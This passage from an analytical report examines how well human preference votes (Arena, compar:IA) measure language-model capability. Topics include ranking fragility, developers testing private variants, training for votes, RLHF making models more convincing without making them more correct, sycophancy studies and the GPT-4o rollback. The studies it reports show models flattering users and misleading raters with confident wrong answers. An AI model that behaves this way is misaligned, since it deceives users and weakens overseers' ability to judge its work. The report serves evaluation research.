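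Human votes agree with benchmarks less closely. *compar:IA* (2026), the French government site's description of its own project, says the site's ranking reflects users' preferences rather than performance on tasks. Zilinskas and colleagues tested how far the two differ by comparing the site's ranking of models with the models' scores on outside tests. Their broadest comparison was with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score.

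| Test | Content | Models matched | Correlation with votes | After adjusting votes for formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many benchmarks combined | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 |
| LiveBench | Mixed, regularly updated | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 |
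| SciCode | Scientific programming | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 |
| Aider Polyglot | Editing code | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 |

The first two figures are the most reliable. A correlation of 0.717 across 38 models has an uncertainty range of roughly 0.5 to 0.8. For Aider Polyglot, with ten models, the range is about −0.3 to 0.8, so the true relationship could be as strong as the one with GPQA Diamond, or there could be none. The difference may also be real, because only about 7% of the votes concerned code, by Zilinskas and colleagues' rough sorting of prompts, and the ranking therefore reflects little about programming ability.

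Adjusting for formatting lowered all seven correlations, but each change was small enough to be due to chance. If formatting were mainly a bias that hid the models' capability, adjusting for it should have raised the correlations. The test is limited, however, because the models matched with the Epoch index did not include GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, whose positions on the public leaderboard change most under style control.

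The French ranking had a correlation of 0.79 with Arena's across 49 models. Both sites collect blind votes on similar kinds of question, but from different voters and in mostly different languages. Arena's ranking predicted the French one only slightly better than the Epoch index did. Some of the disagreement with benchmarks therefore probably comes from differences between groups of voters, or from noise, rather than from a conflict between what people like and what is accurate.

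In an Estonian study, how closely human preferences agreed with benchmark results depended heavily on the benchmark. Lillepalu and Alumäe (2025), in *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark*, had people compare 12 models' anonymous answers to 57 open-ended questions. They then correlated the models' scores in these comparisons with their results on each of seven Estonian tests, using Pearson's correlation, which reflects the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. The correlation was 0.86 for state school exams and 0.80 for finding the word that fits a definition, but 0.48 for correcting grammar and 0.44 for summarising news.

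The weak result for summaries may be due to the test, which scored each summary by how much its wording overlapped with one that a person had written. A good summary can use different words. The result for exams was strong overall, but preference and accuracy ranked some models in opposite orders. GPT-4o answered 90% of the exam questions correctly and Google's much smaller Gemma 2 27B answered 76%, yet people preferred Gemma's answers, giving it a score of 0.64 to GPT-4o's 0.55.

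The largest set of paid human ratings in this literature covers only four models, Meta's Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). More than 2,000 annotators compared each model's replies with those of GPT-3.5 on over 13,000 prompts and conversations. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing Benchmarks* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) compared these ratings with scores on 160 benchmarks. Most correlations between ratings and benchmark scores were strongly positive, but ratings for safety and for resisting attempts to draw out harmful or dishonest replies fell as benchmark scores rose. Ratings for help with language and for open question answering were unrelated to most benchmarks.

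Four models is a very small sample, however many people rate them. Two unrelated rankings of four models match exactly one time in 24, so with 160 benchmarks, several perfect matches would be likely by chance. The models are also four sizes of Llama 2. Measures that improve with size will almost always correlate with each other, so the result mainly confirms that people prefer the larger models and that these also score better on tests.

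*Putting HUMANS first* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.851 between benchmark scores and users' overall satisfaction for seven models that handle audio. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to almost 1, so the result adds to the evidence for a positive relationship but doesn't establish how strong it is.

### Why agreement is weaker among the leading models

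All of these correlations come from comparing strong and weak models together. Someone choosing a model usually compares a few of the best, and the correlation among those is lower, even if people vote the same way. Statisticians call this range restriction. For example, height predicts success at basketball in the general population, but much less well among professionals, who are nearly all tall.

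A model's score in the votes can be treated as the sum of a part that depends on its capability and a part that depends on everything else, such as style, taste and noise. With a correlation of 0.72, which is close to Compar:IA's figure for the Epoch index, capability accounts for 0.72², or about 52%, of the variance in scores (the square of their spread), and everything else accounts for the remaining 48%.

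Now keep only a group of leading models whose capability varies one third as much. The variance due to capability shrinks by a factor of nine, to 0.058, while the rest stays at 0.48:

correlation = √(0.058 / (0.058 + 0.48)) = 0.33

If votes and capability both follow a bell curve, the correlation of 0.72 across the whole field means that the model with more votes is also the more capable one 76% of the time. Among the leaders, where the correlation is 0.33, this drops to 61%, not much better than a coin toss. Capability would account for about half of a typical gap in votes between two models from the whole field, but only about a tenth of a gap between two leaders.

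The one-third figure is an assumption, and the real spread among leading models may well be narrower, since the top ten in Arena's September 2026 table were within 15 Elo points of each other. But the calculation also assumes that style and taste vary as much among leading models as in the whole field. If the leading models write more alike, the correlation would fall less.

The Estonian results allow the formula to be tested on real votes. The exam and voting scores that Lillepalu and Alumäe publish for 12 models have a correlation of 0.84, slightly below the figure they report. Three small models answered only 54% to 57% of the exam questions correctly. Leaving them out halves the spread of exam scores and lowers the correlation to 0.54, while the formula predicts 0.61. The voters, questions and answers are the same in both calculations, so those three models produced much of the agreement.

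A high correlation across the whole field is good evidence that a model near the top of a ranking is more capable than one near the bottom, but weak evidence about which of the top five to use. A buyer choosing among those five would learn more by trying two or three of them on a sample of the intended work and checking the results.

### How a few votes can change first place

When the leaders are this close, even the order of their vote scores can depend on a handful of people. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader of a ranking. Because trying every combination would take far too long, they estimated how much each vote had moved the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated the ranking to check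 that the order had changed.

Removing two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, collected when GPT-4 led the field, moved first place from the January 2024 preview of GPT-4 to the November 2023 preview. The November preview had lost those two votes to Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which ranked 43rd and 45th.

Such upsets have a large effect because the Bradley–Terry model adjusts a model's strength after each vote by the difference between the actual result and the expected one. If a model has a 95% chance of beating a weak opponent, a win raises its strength by only 0.05, while a loss lowers it by 0.95, so one upset cancels 19 expected wins. A leading model that loses to a very weak one may have given a bad answer, but the voter may also have clicked the wrong button. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, mentions that possibility in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are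 statistically fragile, new study warns*.

Other rankings needed more removals.

| Source of the votes or games | Removals needed to change first place | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (web pages) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
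| MT-bench, expert raters | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's ranking was more stable because the benchmark uses 80 carefully written questions and expert raters. That may be part of the reason, but MT-bench also compares only six models, which leaves more room for a clear gap at the top. The basketball result supports this second explanation. That ranking is fragile because the best teams are close, even though nobody disputes who won the games.

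These are worst cases, and removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The finding means that the data could not separate the top two, not that the rest of the ranking is arbitrary. Margins of error already indicate similar uncertainty, though Huang and colleagues found that rankings based on those margins could also lose their sole leader after a few votes were removed.

When one model is far ahead, its first place is unlikely to be due to chance. In *DSArena*, the November 2026 ranking of data-analysis reports, Claude Opus 5 led by 133 points (margin of error 73 to 196) on only 2,038 votes. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), which weighted its raters to match the US and UK populations, also found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the clear winner among 28 models, though many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate.

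A model's position can also depend on when it was on the site. The Bradley–Terry model compares two models that never faced each other by using their results against shared opponents, which works only if the contests stay much the same over time. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the share of Arena prompts in languages other than English grew from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. Of 243 public models, 205 had either been officially retired or almost stopped appearing in contests without being listed as retired. A model that is good at Russian but left the site early would keep a score from when few prompts were in Russian. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed how the others ranked.

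### Picking the best of many variants

Some errors in the ratings depend on who happened to vote on what. A developer can exploit these errors by testing several private variants and publishing only the one that scores best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 private variants from Meta in the weeks before Llama 4's release in April 2025, and 10 from Google between January and March.

Picking the highest score from several variants raises the result even if all the variants are equally good. Each measured score is the true score plus an error, and the typical size of that error is the standard error. One score has a 93.3% chance of being less than 1.5 standard errors above the true score, so the chance that ten scores all are is 0.933^10, or 50%. Half the time, the best of ten identical variants will beat its true score by more than 1.5 standard errors, and the average gain is also about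 1.5. The average gain rises to 2.0 standard errors with 27 variants and 2.2 with 50.

The size of this gain in points depends on the number of votes. After 3,000 votes against similar opponents, the standard error is about 6 Elo points, so the highest-scoring of ten would gain about 10 points by luck. That is most of the gap between first and tenth place in the September table.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives much larger figures from a simulation, but they are inconsistent. One passage gives about 100 points for 10 variants, and another gives about 50 points for 20. Arena replied that the simulation had nothing to do with its site, because the researchers had chosen the spread between variants, and that spread determines the result. By Arena's own analysis, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes gains about 11 points, and the gain fades as new votes come in. The calculation above gives about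 14 points for the same case, so Arena's figure is plausible.

The researchers also ran a test on the real site by entering two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a model from Cohere, the AI company where several of them worked. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Arena objected that the difference was ordinary noise, since the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can publish the higher score and withdraw the lower one benefits from that noise.

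They then entered two versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both candidates for release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. A 38-point gap is harder to attribute to chance. Some of it probably reflects a real difference in how much voters liked the two versions, and that part would remain with new votes.

Arena regards this as a strength. It wrote that any substantial gain has to come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. But "better" here means more popular with voters. Variants of one model usually differ little in capability, so range restriction especially weakens the correlation between votes and capability among them. If that correlation were 0.33, about a tenth of the winner's lead would reflect capability, and the rest would come from luck, style and fit with voters' tastes.

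The two sides also disagreed about fairness. *The Leaderboard Illusion* argues that only a few companies knew they could test many variants. Arena answered that its rules had been public since March 2024, that any developer could enter as many variants as the site could handle, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It promised to state its policy on multiple variants explicitly. If a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, Arena would also mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had collected 2,000 new votes. The new votes would correct a score that was high by luck, but would not remove any advantage from matching voters' tastes.

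### Training a model to win votes

Developers can also train a model on the kind of prompts and answers that do well on Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* tested how much this helps by training three copies of a small Cohere model on the same amount of data, with 0%, 30% or 70% of it from Arena. A language model then compared their answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena.

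| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed flat or fell slightly. Arena pointed out that no people voted in this experiment and that a fixed set of 500 prompts is not the same as its site. Another weakness is that a short round of training on example conversations seldom adds much knowledge, so a flat MMLU score doesn't rule out improvement in other skills, such as following instructions. The experiment shows that a model can gain a lot on Arena-style comparisons without gaining on a test of knowledge, but not whether the extra wins came from more useful answers or only from more popular ones.

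Llama 4 Maverick is the best-known case on LMArena itself. When Meta released the model on 5 April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" (quoted in Willison, 2025), which was not the model that people could download. Three days later, LMArena said that Meta should have made clear that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, added the downloadable version to the site and tightened its rules.

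*Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that in the published contests, the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoji. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" (The Decoder, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*). He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

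Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page gives the downloadable version a score of 132 on the Capabilities Index, which put it 15th of the 101 models Epoch tracked at the time. The experimental version has no score there, so its preference rating of 1417 can't be compared with a measurement of its own capability.

Training for votes also makes the correlations above a weaker guide to future models. They describe the models of the time, some of which developers had built with votes in mind and some not. Remeli and Hardt did not test a model trained to win comparisons. The more a developer trains directly for votes, the less a high rank implies about the model's other abilities, and outsiders can't tell from the ranking alone how much of that training took place.

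## Answers whose correctness the rater cannot check

A developer who trains a model to win votes has the most to gain on questions where voters can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together usually doesn't know, so they judge the answer by whether it is fluent, confident and detailed, and whether it fits what they already thought.

Suppose one of two answers is right and the other is wrong. A share v of voters check well enough to find the right one and vote for it. The rest go by appearance, and a share s of them happen to pick the right one:

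share of votes for the right answer = v + (1 − v) × s

If the answers look equally good, s is 50%. The right answer then gets 80% of the votes when 60% of voters check, and 55% when 10% do. If the wrong answer looks slightly better, so that s is 40%, those figures become 76% and 46%. The wrong answer then wins whenever fewer than one in six voters check, no matter how many people vote.

Remeli and Hardt's language-model judges showed the same weakness on SimpleQA, where a judge with low accuracy on the questions ranked models badly. The best-known evidence about people dates from 2023 and 2024, and later work has changed how much of it can be trusted.

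### Confident wording and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to rate 900 texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The texts were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models. A second group marked ten kinds of error in the same texts, and the researchers estimated how much each kind lowered the overall rating.

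Refusing to answer lowered the crowdworkers' ratings most. Factual errors, and errors in repeating information from the request, lowered them much less. Factual errors take more work to find than refusals. The crowdworkers also agreed with each other less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94).

Raters might not have minded factual errors, but a second experiment showed that they missed many of them. Hosking and colleagues instructed models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, hid the instruction from the raters, and themselves labelled 300 examples for each kind of error. Raters found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers. Raters reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones. The researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter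 and made fewer claims.

The comparison depends on the researchers' own labels, which they admit were not strictly unbiased. They report a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer seemed and how highly people rated it, but this may be because a confident tone is justified more often in good answers.

In newer Arena data from Fradkin and colleagues, voters did penalize gross errors, which partly revises the finding that factual accuracy matters little to them. Voters' failure to notice errors looks like a more persistent problem, since those in Search Arena gave so much credit to irrelevant citations in 2025.

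### Models that copied ChatGPT's style

In 2023 many developers were building cheap chatbots by training small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues built several of these chatbots for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). About 70 crowdworkers compared the chatbots' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer, and rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

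On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, a model with 13 billion parameters scored 20 before it was trained to imitate ChatGPT and 15 afterward, while ChatGPT scored 31. The model's style changed much more than its knowledge. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the share of cases in which the model also did so rose from 13% to 81%, and the share of its answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Narrower training did add knowledge. The same model scored 27 after training on about 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test.

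The 70% figure includes ties, which makes it less impressive than it first appears. A perfect copy of ChatGPT that tied 40% of the time would also score 70%. A more serious problem is that the crowdworkers judged everyday requests, without any coding prompts, while the benchmark asked factual questions. An imitator could have done well with the raters and badly on the benchmark even if the raters missed no errors. Gudibande and colleagues show one confident answer that was completely wrong, but they did not count how many such errors the raters overlooked.

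These models are long obsolete. The 2025 training experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion* found a similar pattern, but it too measured win rates and knowledge on different questions.

### More convincing without being more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured both approval and correctness on the same answers. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way to train chatbots. Developers first train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

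Thirty-five experienced readers judged answers to questions about long passages. They had three minutes for each answer, although a typical passage takes about fifteen minutes to read. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and neither knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

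Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved their answers more often. The last two columns of the table cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
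| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the second reading set-up, the readers misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, which is worse than flipping a coin. They used the full three minutes for both models, so laziness doesn't explain the errors. The trained model supported its wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. Some of the trained model's programs were wrong but passed all of the students' three to five tests. Its programs were also harder to read, so the students had to rely more on those tests.

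People widely cited the study as evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then inspected its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that it cut each story down to its first few hundred tokens. According to GPT-4o, this left too little text to answer 86% to 88% of the questions, so the model could not learn to answer them correctly. The reward model was given none of the story, so it could only reward answers that sounded right.

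Chandna and colleagues reran the set-up that used Arena votes, with a newer model, the full stories and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to guessing, but the original pattern did not return. The missing text explains why the model failed to learn, but not everything about the original result. Wen's team, whose paper had not mentioned the cuts, defended them as realistic because human raters also lack time to check long documents.

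The rerun involved no human raters and covered only one of the three set-ups. The programming code also cut off about a third of the problems, and nobody has shown how much that mattered. Wen and colleagues' measurements of people still stand. Motivated readers and programmers approved many wrong answers, and approved more of them once a model had learned to sound right. It is much less clear how often normal training produces such a model. The rerun suggests that when a model can find the right answer, giving it is a good way to earn approval, so the danger may be greatest on questions too hard for both the model and the rater.

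### Flattery

Raters who can't check an answer can also judge it by whether it agrees with their own view, which is reasonable in some cases. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a user and a model are each right 80% of the time, with unrelated mistakes. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time. When they disagree, each is right half the time. A user who can't check should therefore trust an answer more if it matches their own. But the user would also give this extra trust to every answer from a model that always agrees with them, and those answers are right only 80% of the time, as often as the user's own.

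Researchers call this tendency to agree with or flatter users sycophancy. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality than other answers and reported a 13% higher likelihood of using the model again. According to the 2026 version in *Science*, which covers 2,405 participants, a single sycophantic conversation also made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict, so the answers they liked more were not obviously better for them.

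In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

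More flattery may not always earn better ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) made four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the fourth had no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 82% of the time, the version with no special instructions 60%, and the strongly sycophantic version 9%.

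Two hundred people then discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, each with one of the versions. They gave the accuracy-first version an average satisfaction rating of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for the ordinary one, and rated it less respectful than any of the others. The ordinary and sycophantic versions did not differ significantly.

These policy questions had no correct answers, so participants could not see the first version's advantage in accuracy. The instructions may also have changed the first version's tone, and Naveed and Fain could not separate that effect from the change in how often it agreed, so people may have disliked its tone rather than its independence.

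*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that users rated a chatbot slightly lower when it was instructed to be more sycophantic than usual. The 1,500 participants used chatbots for help with decisions such as how to invest money. The more sycophantic version scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment than the ordinary one. The ordinary version was already sycophantic, as were all 102 other models the study tested. Users may therefore mark a model down for agreeing less than they are used to, without rewarding it for agreeing more. If so, lower ratings would discourage developers from making a model more willing to disagree, even if that made it more accurate.

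The best-documented failure of this kind is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished rolling out in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

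Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch process included no test for it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. In its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

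OpenAI published no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from the thumbs data. But OpenAI used the same kind of user feedback in both training and testing, so testing was unlikely to reveal errors that the feedback's bias had caused in training.

### Experts and ordinary voters

The testers' doubts about GPT-4o suggest that experts might make better judges. Miroyan and colleagues compared experts with users on Search Arena by having three experts judge 100 of the contests that users had voted on. Leaving out ties, the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random voting. With so few contests, the true figure could be anywhere from about 59% to 77%.

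If the experts were always right, 68% agreement would mean that users were right 68% of the time. But agreement would also be 68% if users and experts each picked the better answer 80% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated (0.8² + 0.2²). The experts were at a disadvantage, because only the person who wrote a prompt knows what they wanted from it. Agreement also doesn't prove accuracy, since both groups might prefer the longer answer.

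Expertise alone doesn't solve the problem. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study changed their preferences when the weaker document became the longer one, and the student programmers in Wen's study approved 30% of the wrong programs even before the model was trained with RLHF. Time may matter as much as knowledge. In Wen's reading task, groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers, while the raters who made many mistakes were experienced readers with three minutes each. An expert who votes after a quick read may do little better than anyone else, which is one reason to have professionals grade finished work at length.

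### Requests with no single correct answer

Defenders of preference ratings can reply that many requests have no correct answer. If someone asks for a poem and prefers the first of two, no expert can show that they are mistaken. Their preference is direct evidence of how well the model did what they wanted.

People also want different things from AI. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed how 1,500 people in 75 countries said they would instruct a chatbot to behave. Some wanted it to seem human and others did not. Fewer than a quarter asked for any single value except truthfulness, which 49% asked for. Some of these people meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views included. This partly supports the reply, because no single answer key could satisfy all of them. But correctness was still the most common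 request, and it is one of the hardest qualities to judge from a quick read.

How much a vote reveals therefore depends on whether the request has a correct answer and whether the user can recognise it.

| Request | Can the user judge the answer? | What the vote mainly shows |
|---|---|---|
| A poem, a toast or a name for a shop | Yes, by their own taste | How well the answer suits that user |
| A politer version of the user's own email | Mostly, because they know what they meant | How well the model did the task |
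| A test question the user already knows the answer to | Yes | Accuracy, usually on easy questions |
| A short program | Partly, by running it | Whether it works in the cases they tried |
| A fact to look up | Only if they open a source | How credible the answer looks, unless they check |
| Medical advice, or a summary of a report they haven't read | Rarely | How credible the answer looks |

Many requests fall into more than one row. Someone who asks which laptop to buy can judge whether the suggestion suits them, but may not know whether the stated battery life is right. On Search Arena, 19.3% of prompts asked for a simple fact. The rest included requests for analysis, recommendations and explanations, which often involve both facts and taste. Voters seem to apply different standards to different requests, since longer answers had less than half the advantage on simple factual prompts that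 they had across all prompts.

Arena could count only the votes on requests that users can judge, but a prompt rarely shows what its author knows. One exception is the question of how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", which people use to test chatbots. Jung and colleagues found it 205 times in their Arena data. Any voter can check the answer by counting, but once every leading model gets such a question right, votes on it no longer help show which model is more accurate.

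## How expectations change what people report

People who can't check an answer may also rely on what they have heard about the model, if they know which one they are rating.

A person's beliefs about a model can affect the evidence in three ways. They can change the rating alone, so that two people score the same answer differently. They can also change how the person uses the model. Someone who thinks a model is clever may explain the task more fully or try again after a bad answer, and so get better answers to rate. Finally, they can change the person's own performance, for instance if the person concentrates harder because they think they have help.

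The first route makes the rating an inaccurate account of the session. With the second, the rating may accurately reflect a better session, but the user caused part of the improvement. With the third, even measured completion times would improve, though the model did nothing to cause it.

### Why hype can raise or lower a rating

Consumer researchers studied the first route long before chatbots, and their theories disagree about its direction. Let Q be the rating a user would give with no prior belief, and E the rating they expect to give before they start. In assimilation, the expectation pulls the rating towards itself:

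rating = Q + a × (E − Q)

In contrast, the user judges the product against the expectation, which pushes the rating away:

rating = Q − c × (E − Q)

Both a and c are positive fractions that set the strength of the effect. For example, a model might earn 6 out of 10 from someone with no prior belief, while another user expects a 9 after reading the launch coverage. If a and c are both 0.3, assimilation raises the second user's rating to 6.9, whereas contrast lowers it to 5.1.

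A third theory, expectation-disconfirmation, comes from Richard Oliver's *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (1980), which tested it on people's satisfaction with a flu inoculation. Satisfaction depends on the expectation and on the gap between expectation and experience. In its simplest form, with k, m and n as constants:

satisfaction = k + m × E + n × (Q − E)

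Collecting the terms in E gives k + nQ + (m − n)E. Hype raises satisfaction if m is larger than n and lowers it if n is larger, so the theory can't predict the direction until someone has measured the two weights. Bhattacherjee (2001), in *Understanding Information Systems Continuance*, applied the idea to whether people keep using an information system.

In some accounts, satisfaction depends only on the gap between what people expected and what they got, so hype always lowers satisfaction. TheorizeIt's *Expectation confirmation theory* notes that people who expect something bad and get it are unlikely to be pleased, which is an objection to treating confirmation as satisfying. In a model with only the gap, these people would be as satisfied as those who expected something excellent and got it.

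Assimilation and contrast can also both occur, depending on the size of the gap. If a user overlooks a small gap but resents a large one, then in the example above, expecting a 7 would raise the rating to 6.3, while expecting a 9 would lower it to 5.1. Brown, Venkatesh and Goyal (2014), in *Expectation Confirmation in Information Systems Research*, compared six models using data collected from 1,113 people at two points in time. The model that combined assimilation and contrast best explained how expected and experienced usefulness related to people's satisfaction, use and intention to use a system. Because it was a field study, people's expectations may have differed for reasons that also affected their satisfaction. *Expectation Confirmation in Technology Use* (2012), by the same researchers, argued that the model also needs prospect theory, in which falling short of expectations would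 lower satisfaction more than exceeding them by an equal amount would raise it.

An experiment by Michalco and colleagues on computer games fits the combined model. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) reports that seeing good reviews raised players' ratings of a game that lived up to them and lowered their ratings of an unenjoyable game, and that the second effect was stronger.

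Expectations can therefore raise or lower a rating, so subtracting a fixed amount can't correct for hype. Contrast with expectations may also explain why Arena's blind voters became harder to please as AI in general improved.

### Experiments with imaginary AI help

To isolate the effect of belief, researchers have used sham AI, which does nothing but is presented to participants as AI help. It works like the sugar pill in a drug trial. These experiments study the effect of the sham itself, though researchers can also use a sham as a control when they test a real system.

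Kosch and colleagues ran two such experiments online. In the first, people unscrambled the letters of 20 English words, with 45 seconds for each. The researchers told one group that an AI would read their pulse and facial expressions through the webcam and choose puzzles of suitable difficulty. They told a second group that the difficulty would depend on their errors, and a third that the difficulty would not adapt. Everyone actually got the same 20 words in random order. Before and after the puzzles, people rated their performance relative to the other groups on a scale from 1 to 7.

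Of the 369 participants, 255 remained in the analysis. Most of the others had failed a quiz on the instructions. The group given the error-based story expected to do better than the group with no help, and afterwards believed they had. The webcam story had no significant effect on either rating.

In the second experiment, 100 people (75 in the analysis) each attempted 40 puzzles with the imaginary webcam AI and 40 without it, in either order. This time, the webcam story led people to expect to do better with the AI, and they still rated their performance with it higher afterwards. They expected to solve 24.4 of the 40 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it, but actually solved about 24.5 and 24.3. On average, they predicted their score with the AI accurately and underestimated their score without it.

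People who expected a larger benefit from the AI tended to do relatively better with it (correlation 0.28). Kosch and colleagues regard this as partial support for an effect of expectations on performance. This support is weak, because the experiment raised expectations without raising the average number of puzzles solved. Practice could also produce the correlation. People who got the AI second had already solved 40 puzzles, so practice may have led them both to expect to do better and to do better.

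Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, tried to lower expectations as well as raise them. They tested 66 people in a laboratory and analysed data from 64. A letter flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second, and participants pressed a key to show which of two letters they had seen. Everyone did 200 trials with a sham AI "active" and 200 with it "inactive". The AI supposedly adjusted the pace to their stress, which electrodes on their fingers measured. One group read that the system was reliable and had improved earlier users' performance. The other read that it was unreliable and had made users perform worse and feel more stressed.

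The negative description made little difference. On average, across both groups and across estimates made before and after the task, people put their score at 142 of 200 letters right with the AI and 130 without it.

One possible reason is that people had skimmed the description. Kloft and colleagues therefore ran an online replication with 95 people (90 in the analysis), who all read the negative version and then stated their expectations without doing the task. Half had to answer questions about the description correctly before they could continue, while the others answered the same questions but could continue even if they got them wrong.

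| Expectation after the negative description | Free to continue | Had to show they understood it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance with AI (4 is neutral, 7 most favourable) | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| Speed with AI (50 is neutral, 100 fastest) | 70 | 61 |
| Extra correct answers with AI, out of 200 | 20 | 3 |

Inattention explains part of the optimism. People who had understood the warning no longer expected significantly more correct answers, but they still expected to be faster and to do better overall. Many said this was because they believed AI is there to help or that AI systems generally work well. A single description may not change such a general belief, so adding a disclaimer may not neutralise hype.

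### Does belief improve performance?

In the letter task, people were slightly faster and more accurate when they thought the sham AI was on. Kloft and colleagues fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence until there is enough to choose. Under this model, people gathered evidence faster when they thought the AI was on, and waited for slightly more of it.

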